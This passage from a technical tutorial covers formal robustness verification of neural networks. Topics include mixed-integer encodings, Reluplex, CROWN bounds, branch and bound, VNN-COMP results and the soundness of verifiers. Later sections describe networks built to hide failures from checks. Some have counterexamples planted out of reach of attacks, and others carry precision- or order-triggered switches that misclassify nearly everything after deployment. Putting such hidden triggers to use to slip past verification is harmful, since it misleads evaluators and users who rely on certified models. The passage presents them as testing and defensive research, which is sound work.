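| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 8x − 5.4 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

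All four minima for B are positive, which proves that B has no counterexample in the interval. For A, the calculation returns the counterexample x = 0.7, with a margin of −1.

Three ReLUs have eight on/off patterns, but only four of them occur here, because the ReLU at 0.7 can't be on while the one at 0.6 is off. In general, n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns. A single layer of 100 ReLUs has about 10³⁰ patterns. At most 79 million of them can occur if the network has five inputs, but all of them can occur if it has 100 or more. Verifiers for image networks therefore need ways to rule out many patterns at once.

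### One ReLU as a set of inequalities

One approach is to hand the whole question to a mixed-integer solver. This is general-purpose software that minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an efficient way to write a ReLU in this form. Let z be the ReLU's input and y its output, and suppose z stays between l and u over the region, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

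y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a is 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force y to be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. If a is 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a) force y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the pairs of z and y that the ReLU produces.

The solver first solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which a may be any number from 0 to 1. For the ReLU at 0.6, z runs from −0.6 to 0.4, and the relaxed inequalities allow any y from the true output up to 0.4x. The relaxation includes every real input together with some combinations that no input produces, so its minimum is never higher than the true lowest margin. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust. Otherwise the solver picks one of the a variables, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and solves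 both copies.

#### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the region is stable. It is always on or always off, so it needs no variable a. Only the unstable ReLUs add cases to the search. In tests on handwritten digits at an L∞ radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that the time per image depended much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total:

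| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Average time per image | Images unresolved at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | none |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | none |
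| One hidden layer, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long to verify. Verification time also depended on how many wrong classes the verifier could rule out in advance by showing that their scores always stay below some other score. It could rule out none for the network with 500 ReLUs, which was the slowest.

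Whether a ReLU counts as unstable depends on how accurately the verifier computes l and u. Tjeng and his co-authors first compute a rough range for each ReLU. If that range includes zero, they compute a tighter one by linear programming, which is slower. Accurate limits also tighten the relaxation for ReLUs that remain unstable. Some earlier encodings used a symmetric range, from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For the ReLU at 0.6, this raises the relaxed cap on y from 0.4x to 0.5x. On the small provably trained network, using a symmetric range increased the average time from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. With the full method, the solver didn't have to split for at least half of the images.

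### Reluplex and the worst case

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, puts off splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It first treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables and looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, including a margin of zero or less. Then it finds ReLUs whose outputs are wrong for their inputs and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repairs.

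On network A, Reluplex might start with x = 0.3 and an output of 0.05 for the ReLU at 0.6. The margin is then 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, as required, but the ReLU's input is −0.3, so its output should be 0. Reluplex can repair this by raising the input to 0.05, which moves x to 0.65. The other two ReLUs are off there, so every ReLU's output now matches its input, and 0.65 is a real counterexample. On network B, the ReLU at 0.6 needs an output of 0.125 to bring the margin to zero, which puts x at 0.725. But then the ReLU at 0.7 is on and raises the margin to 0.4. Further repairs can't succeed because B has no counterexample, and Reluplex has to split to prove that none exists.

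Tjeng and his co-authors compared their solver's running times with published Reluplex times for finding the nearest counterexample in L∞ on small digit classifiers. Their solver was 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

#### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and his co-authors also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but that finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as a large family of famous problems. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate this clause:

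1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. A network can add up these results to test whether all the clauses hold, and use more ReLUs to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. A fast method for deciding whether such a network has an input that passes would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built this way, with up to 100 variables each.

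No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. If they are right, no verifier can be both complete and fast on every network. But the theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, so a typical trained network may still be easy to verify at a small radius. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 SAT ReLU questions, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Random formulas of this size are fairly easy for specialised 3-SAT solvers, so this result is weak evidence about harder cases.

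How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. ReLUSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. The rewritten network has the same counterexamples as the original but is harder to verify. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, solved 78% of the questions in 2025 and 100% in 2026, when the benchmark was smaller.

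### Bounding the margin over a whole piece

Solving a linear program for every case is too slow for large networks. Computing a lower bound on the margin over a whole piece of the region is faster, because one bound covers every pattern in that piece and can rule them all out at once.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every value the network computes, layer by layer. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum comes from taking the lower end of each range with a positive weight and the upper end of each range with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

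For inputs from 0 to 1, the ReLUs at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have outputs of at most 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and at least 0. The margin of network B is therefore at least

1 − 8 × 0.4 + 16 × 0 − 8 × 0.2 = −3.8.

This bound is far below the true minimum of 0.2 because it combines values that never occur together. The ReLUs at 0.6 and 0.8 reach their highest outputs at x = 1, where the ReLU at 0.7 outputs 0.3, not 0.

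The bound is still correct but not positive, so a verifier that stops here returns "unknown". A loose bound can prevent the verifier from reaching an answer, but it can't cause a vulnerable network to be certified as robust.

#### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with zero in between. Its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining its values at the two ends, and at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. A stable ReLU is a straight line over its range, so it needs no approximation. CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the lower bound valid, until it has a lower bound on the margin that is a linear function of the network's input.

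Linear bounds preserve the connection between numbers that depend on the same input. On the piece from 0.8 to 1, where all of B's ReLUs are on, interval bounds give −2.2 because they treat the ReLU outputs as unrelated. Linear bounds give exactly 1, since the linear functions cancel.

On the whole interval, the upper lines for the ReLUs at 0.6 and 0.8 are 0.4x and 0.2x, so B's margin is at least

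1 − 3.2x + 16α(x − 0.7) − 1.6x.

CROWN sets α by a fixed rule, which gives α = 0 here, and the bound is again −3.8, attained at x = 1. With α = 0.3, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −2.36. This is the best bound these lines can give, and it is also the minimum of the mixed-integer relaxation.

The looseness matters on trained networks too. Tjeng and his co-authors computed the exact distance to the nearest counterexample for small digit-classification networks and compared it with lower bounds from several fast methods. Under the L∞ norm, even the best of these bounds averaged less than half the true distance. Such a method might prove a network robust only up to a radius of 0.05 when it is actually robust up to 0.1.

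### Branch and bound

Bounds usually become tighter on smaller pieces, because more ReLUs are stable and the lines fit the remaining ones more closely. Branch and bound uses this to turn a method that often answers "unknown" into an exhaustive search:

1. Start a list that contains the whole region.
2. Take a piece from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the piece has no counterexample, and the verifier discards it.
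3. If the bound isn't positive, run the network on a promising point in the piece, such as the point where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or less, stop and report the counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the piece in two and add both parts to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the list becomes empty, report that the region is robust.

A "robust" verdict covers every point, because the discarded pieces together make up the whole region. With the best linear bounds and splits down the middle, the search on network B needs five bounds:

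| Piece | Lower bound on B's margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2.36 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.92 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.04 | discard |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.6 | discard |

The search proves B robust without placing a split at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The piece from 0.5 to 0.75 contains two of these points, but its bound is just tight enough. On network A, the first bound reaches its lowest value, −7.4, at x = 0.7. Step 3 runs the network there, gets −1 and ends the search. Most verifiers also run an attack such as PGD before they compute any bounds, since finding a counterexample makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

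#### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

The search on B split the input range. A verifier can also split on a ReLU, separating the inputs where it is on from those where it is off. On B, a single split on the ReLU at 0.7 is enough, because new linear bounds give 0.2 both below and above 0.7. A split on the ReLU at 0.8 is less useful, because it leaves a bound of −0.4 on the piece from 0 to 0.8. Considerable effort therefore goes into choosing the next split.

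Input splits work well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴. ReLU splits don't depend on the number of inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

Splitting on ReLUs is also certain to end if the verifier solves the final pieces exactly. After splitting every unstable ReLU, each remaining piece has only one pattern, and linear programming finds the exact lowest margin in that piece. Splitting on inputs may never end when the lowest margin is exactly zero. In the earlier example with k = 10, the only counterexample is the tie at 0.7. Repeatedly halving the interval never produces 0.7 as an endpoint or midpoint, and the interval bound on the piece around 0.7 stays negative however small the piece is. A verifier that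 used only these bounds and tested only these points would split forever.

### How α,β-CROWN speeds up the search

α,β-CROWN, which several American universities and RWTH Aachen developed, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, which can bound many pieces at the same time. Its creators have improved it mainly by getting more out of each bound, so that the search needs fewer splits. The improvements are easiest to see on network B.

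**Optimised slopes.** α-CROWN adjusts the slope α of each lower line by gradient ascent, which raises the bound for the whole interval from −3.8 to −2.36. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

**Split constraints.** Suppose the verifier splits on the ReLU at 0.7 and examines the part where that ReLU is off, x ≤ 0.7. If it keeps the old lines for the other two ReLUs, the margin is at least 1 − 4.8x. The minimum of this bound over the old range is −3.8, at x = 1, but x = 1 is outside this part. β-CROWN adds a term β(x − 0.7), with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive when x ≤ 0.7, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 4.8, the bound becomes −2.36. The method also uses gradient ascent to find good values of β, so it can account for splits deep inside a network without solving a linear program for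 each piece.

**Clip-and-Verify.** The bound in this part is still negative because the lines for the other ReLUs were computed before the split, for x between 0 and 1. Clip-and-Verify, introduced in 2025, uses the constraints to shrink this range and then tightens the earlier bounds. With x at most 0.7, the ReLU at 0.8 is always off, the upper line for the ReLU at 0.6 falls from 0.4x to x/7, and the bound on the margin rises to 0.2. The method can also remove the part of a piece that a bound has already settled. For example, the line 1 − 4.8x is positive for every x below about 0.208, so the search can drop those values. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers say the method cut both problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

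**Cutting planes.** A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but some combinations in the relaxation violate. On B, the output of the ReLU at 0.6 is never more than 0.1 above that of the ReLU at 0.7, which in turn is never below that of the ReLU at 0.8. If we call the three outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, the margin is

1 − 8(y₁ − y₂) + 8(y₂ − y₃) ≥ 1 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.2.

These two inequalities prove B robust without any split. In a large network, useful inequalities are hard to find. GCP-CROWN can add general cutting planes to the bound calculation, and BICCOS derives new cutting planes from pieces that the search has already ruled out. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses a related idea from 3-SAT solvers. When it shows that a combination of on and off states can't contain a counterexample, it records the conflict and skips every later piece with that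 combination.

Another component, GenBaB, extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid and the operations inside transformers. These functions are curved, so no finite number of splits makes the network exactly linear. The bounds can still become tight enough to settle whether a property holds, but the argument that ReLU splits must eventually end no longer applies. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver like the one Tjeng and his co-authors used.

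### Results from VNN-COMP

The best evidence of what these methods can do in practice comes from VNN-COMP. The organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of similar cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. In 2025 and 2026 there was no bonus for speed. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, then add up each verifier's scores. A benchmark with 12 questions therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

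The proposer of each benchmark sets its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. For example, each question about small colour photographs gets 100 seconds, and each sentence-classification question gets 20. The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG16.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2, followed by PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, with 987.2. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. The table shows how many questions it solved on some of the benchmarks in both years:

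| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs and counterexamples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 139 and 47 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 418 and 662 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 | 160 | 127 and 33 |
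| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 175 | 177 | 139 and 38 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 123 | 123 and 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 43 | 36 | 0 and 36 |
| VGG16 (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 and 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance questions. When researchers first tried them, solution times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In both years, at least three verifiers solved all 186 questions, each within 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

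Size alone is again a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every question about VGG16 but left unsolved more than a third of those about the vision transformers, although VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 questions allow changes to only a few pixels, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The transformers contain curved operations that are harder to bound. No verifier proved any case on the traffic-sign networks in either year. These networks reduce many of their internal values to +1 or −1, and the radii go up to 15 steps on the 8-bit pixel scale.

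#### Why solved shares are not robustness rates

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 175 (87.5%) of the 200 TinyImageNet questions. It found counterexamples for 38 images and proved the network robust on the other 137, or 68.5% of the 200. That percentage doesn't describe a random sample of test images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, filtered the images first. The filter was like the one for CIFAR-100, where the team had removed images that plain CROWN could already prove robust.

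For the vision transformers, the team also removed images on which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. This explains why α,β-CROWN found no counterexamples on the remaining images, and it means the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often the networks fail. The filters make sense for a competition, because instances that every program can solve don't help to rank the programs.

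The same team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks of 2026, alone or with partners. That may favour its own verifier, although the filters removed cases that would have been easy for α,β-CROWN. Comparisons between years are also uncertain. The rise from 129 to 160 on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a different sample of images, and the organisers have suggested adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

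#### New verifiers in 2026

The runner-up in 2026 was a newcomer, Vibecheck, with 2,278.6 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines many of the techniques above, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet it was slightly ahead, solving 178 of 200. An AI agent can therefore already help a small team build a nearly state-of-the-art verifier in a few months, at least when the methods are public.

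Another entry, Konstantin Kaulen's deliberately basic SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs PGD, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds once, and stops if the case is still undecided. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It proved nothing on TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, as we would expect, because those benchmarks were filtered to remove cases that plain CROWN can prove. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, however, it proved 120 of the 121 cases that α,β-CROWN proved. An evaluator can reasonably compute bounds once and use branch and bound only on the cases that remain.

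### What a time limit does to completeness

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer "given enough time", but every real evaluation has a time limit. Tjeng et al. point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of the questions. Its advantage is that it can settle more of them with a longer limit.

The difference can be small. With a limit of 1,200 seconds on the main solve, their verifier left only 0.31% of test images unresolved on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. But the network misclassified 73% of the images before any change, so most needed no search. The unresolved images make up about 1% of those it classified correctly.

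Within a time limit, a complete verifier can also do worse than an incomplete one. On the digit network with 500 ReLUs, the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on 372 images that were proved robust by an incomplete method suited to the way the network was trained. An evaluator with both kinds of verifier should run both and combine their proofs.

For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six recent image networks trained for provable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and these took about 35 days of computing in total. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. On CIFAR-10, widening the architecture raised the rate from 6.6% to 14.3% at a radius of 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255.

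A longer time limit may not help much with the questions that remain. If every piece needs another split, each further level doubles the number of pieces. Raising the limit from 1,000 seconds to a full day allows only about six more levels. A question that needs 20 more levels than the 1,000-second run reached would take about 30 years. Better bounds or better choices of where to split can help far more than a longer run.

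When a run stops early, the pieces already discarded are still known to contain no counterexamples, and the lowest bound among the remaining pieces is a valid lower bound on the margin of the whole region. If the search on network B had stopped after the first split, it would have proved that every input from 0 to 0.5 is safe and that the margin never falls below −0.92, but the verdict for the whole region would have been "unknown". An evaluator should report such cases separately, along with the time limit and the hardware, because a timeout is not evidence of either robustness or failure.

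## Checking that a verdict is correct

Even a completed search can return a wrong answer, because verifiers are large programs with bugs, and both the verifier and the network round numbers at almost every step. An evaluator can check a reported counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check for a "robust" verdict.

### Replaying a counterexample

To check a counterexample, an evaluator can:

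1. round each number to a value that the deployed system can receive, such as a whole 8-bit pixel level;
2. confirm that the rounded input still lies in the perturbation region;
3. run the deployed network on it, with the same preprocessing, numerical precision and hardware;
4. confirm that the margin is zero or less.

Step 2 comes after the rounding because rounding can move an input out of the region. An L∞ radius of 0.1 is 25.5 steps on the 8-bit scale. If a counterexample raises a pixel by the full 25.5 steps, rounding up increases the change to 26 steps, which is outside the region. Rounding towards the original image avoids this. Even if the network classifies the rounded image correctly, it may misclassify other images on the grid.

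In VNN-COMP 2025, verifiers had to submit the network's output along with each counterexample. Some outputs were missing, and others didn't match what the organisers' software computed. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers therefore ignored all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. The organisers also added a tolerance because some counterexamples were hardware-dependent, a problem they had not noticed in earlier competitions.

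Network A shows how a counterexample can hold on one machine and fail on another. At the input 0.65, its exact margin is zero. Computers can't store 0.65 or 0.6 exactly, so they round both. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, the margin comes out at −9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the input counts as a counterexample. In single precision, which keeps about seven, it comes out at +9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the network classifies the input correctly. The competition's alternative rule, which has a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, would accept this counterexample at either precision.

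An evaluator can often search for a worse failure nearby instead of relying on a tolerance. On network A, moving from 0.65 to 0.7 lowers the margin to −1, which no ordinary rounding error could reverse. If the margin stays within a millionth of zero, the evaluator should report the margin and the machine used to compute it.

The choice of rule can change the result of a comparison. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the verifier NNV reported 190 of 200 cases robust, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their answers conflict on at least 19 cases. With zero tolerance, NNV received credit for all 190 and came first. With a nonzero tolerance, it received 19 penalties and scored zero. NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicting answers.

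### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Competitions mostly expose a false "robust" verdict when another program finds a counterexample. This check fails on hard cases where no program finds one. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that every case in a vision transformer benchmark was robust. No participant found a counterexample, but the organisers later traced Marabou's results to a problem with an external solver.

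*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to have counterexamples at known points. A verifier that reports "robust" on such a case is wrong, even if no attack finds the counterexample.

#### How the training hides them

Each input consists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, and its label is chosen at random from two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 inputs and planted a counterexample near ten of them. They made each counterexample by moving every number in the input up or down by 98 to 100% of the radius, which was 0.2 or 0.5 in L∞.

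The training then pursued two conflicting aims. One part of the loss made the network misclassify the planted points, while the other used adversarial training to make it classify everything else in the regions correctly. Two techniques made this combination work:

- **A small target margin.** Ordinary cross-entropy keeps pushing the wrong class's score upwards, which makes the planted point easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01. In tests on four network settings, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples from between 0 and 1.2 out of ten to between 5.8 and 10.
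- **A memory of past attacks.** Training against a new attack often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones. The researchers therefore trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. With only the newest attack, no planted counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings.

The test used 26 trained networks, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Each input region was attacked with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, a total of five million PGD steps per region. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were found by neither attack.

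The surviving points are hard to find partly because they lie so close to correctly classified inputs. The average L∞ distance to the decision boundary was about 0.00026 on one convolutional network with radius 0.5, and about 0.00073 on a transformer with radius 0.2. A cube extending 0.00026 in every direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the convolutional network's 25-dimensional region. Random starts have essentially no chance of landing in such a cube, and adversarial training has removed most of the slopes that might lead a gradient attack there.

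#### The false "robust" verdicts

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per case, testing two versions of Marabou and two ways of splitting for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Three of the verifiers reported "robust" on cases with a known counterexample:

| Verifier | Networks with false verdicts | Hidden counterexamples in them | False "robust" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | two with average pooling | 10 | 10 |
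| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | the same two | 10 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | the same two | 10 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | the same two | 10 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh units, two transformers | 30 | 29 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false verdicts, but neither could run the transformers.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both verifiers compute bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled some average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it doesn't, so the library computed bounds for the wrong calculation, and it gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is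 still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

A verifier can also pass this test because it fails to finish a proof. Zhou and colleagues inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the input region and the ranges computed inside the network. The planted points lie within 2% of the region's edge, so shrinking the region by 3% excludes them. Yet the first false "robust" verdict appeared only after shrinking by 26 to 50%, depending on the network, probably because the verifiers couldn't complete a proof even for a somewhat smaller region. Another bug randomly discarded some of the new pieces at each round of branch and bound, and the benchmark didn't detect it until it discarded about 40% of them. SoundnessBench can therefore expose a serious bug, but passing it doesn't prove that a verifier has none.

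#### What the planted points show about attacks

The results cast at least as much doubt on attacks. On a network where five million PGD steps and AutoAttack found none of the ten planted points, the empirical robust accuracy on the 20 inputs is 100%, but the true robust accuracy is at most 50%. More restarts of the same attack would probably have made little difference.

However, these networks are artificial. They learned random labels for 20 inputs, and their training was designed to hide failures from PGD. They show that attack results can differ greatly from a network's true robustness, but they don't show that this happens in ordinary image classifiers. This possibility matters most to an evaluator who receives a network from someone who might have planted a failure in it.

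The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of SoundnessBench for VNN-COMP 2025, with 50 cases that all contain a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50, NeuralSAT in 30, and CORA in none, so one search can find a counterexample that another misses. But the team knew how the cases were made, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well α,β-CROWN would do on cases designed by others.

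NeuralSAT reported "robust" on 12 of the 50 cases and CORA on 18, and all 30 answers contradict how the benchmark was built. The organisers penalised these answers only under the rule with a tolerance, which suggests that the counterexamples had margins within a millionth of zero on the organisers' machine. With zero tolerance, both verifiers earned points for them. The organisers are considering using the known answers in future competitions where a benchmark has them.

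### Three ways that rounding can invalidate a proof

Rounding can also lead to a false verdict when the verifier's method is mathematically correct. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. The computer therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, and

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

gives 0. Double precision can store 16,777,217, so the same calculation gives 1. Errors like this can occur in the verifier, in the network that it analyses, or in both.

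#### Rounding inside the solver

Mixed-integer solvers normally work in floating point, which introduces numerical errors. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a failure that these errors hide from a complete verifier. Szász and colleagues later ran ten verifier configurations on that network. MIPVerify (by Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely partly on an optimization solver, wrongly reported it robust. Five configurations that propagate bounds through the network gave no false verdict. Of the remaining two, one stopped with a solver error and the other had no suitable version of the network to test.

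#### Adversarial images for verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found failures in ordinary trained networks that MIPVerify had declared robust. The attacker in their study can choose the starting image but can't change the network. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just reports it robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less changes the verdict.
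2. Use MIPVerify to find a point in the region where the margin is almost zero.
3. Run the network on that point and make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of the image, keeping those that lower the computed margin.

The last step works because rounding makes the computed margin fluctuate irregularly when the input changes very slightly. If the exact margin is smaller than the fluctuation, some nearby image will probably have a negative computed margin.

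Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions on a processor or graphics card. They found an adversarial image in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The attack starts from images that were specially darkened to have almost no margin, so it doesn't show that "robust" verdicts on ordinary test images are often false. CROWN, which computes looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Loose bounds can therefore protect against rounding errors by accident. Jia and Rinard got around this protection when they could also design the network.

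#### A deployed network that differs from the verified one

Numerical precision and the order of additions can change when a network moves to another machine. Szász and his co-authors used these differences to build networks that behave normally in one setting and misclassify almost everything in another. They added a detector unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, or the equivalent with 2⁵³ for double precision. Its output of 0 or 1 switches the misclassification on or off. One such network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

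Other detectors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. In single precision, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives 2 when the computer adds from left to right. If it starts with 2²⁴, it rounds away each 1 as it adds it and gets 0. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the software and on how many images the network processes at once. With the library PyTorch on a graphics card, one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

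The researchers tested ten verifier configurations on one precision-triggered network and three order-triggered ones. A configuration missed a behaviour if it reported any of 100 test images as robust when the network could misclassify that image in another setting. All ten missed the precision-triggered behaviour and the hardest order-triggered one, six missed the intermediate order-triggered one, and none missed the easiest.

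The researchers built these networks to deceive verifiers, and none of the eight environments they tried activated the hardest order trigger. An ordinary network is very unlikely to contain such a switch. But an evaluator who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume it has none, and a proof about exact arithmetic won't reveal one.

### Remedies and their limits

#### Comparing several verifiers

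If two verifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, and a valid counterexample shows which one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because verifiers can share code or assumptions. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake on the pooling networks because they used the same library. The ten configurations Szász et al. tested use several different methods, but all failed to account for a change of precision or order. A second verifier is a better check if it computes bounds by a different method and, ideally, shares no code with the first.

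#### Adding a safety allowance

To allow for rounding errors, an evaluator can require the lowest margin to exceed a small positive number, or verify a slightly larger radius than needed. This is sensible for an ordinary network, since its rounding errors are usually tiny. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives some evidence. It studies a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. Because the certifier assumes that the network also computes exactly, it gave false "robust" verdicts on three ordinary networks, but only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over 8-bit images found no false verdicts.

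It is hard to know how large the allowance has to be. Murray took the MNIST network and added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer, then subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near 1,000,000, single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the addition rounds away the finer digits of each unit's value. The rounding error in the scores grew about a millionfold, while test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still classed 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust at radius 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false verdicts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. An allowance based on experience with ordinary networks would probably be far too small for networks altered this way.

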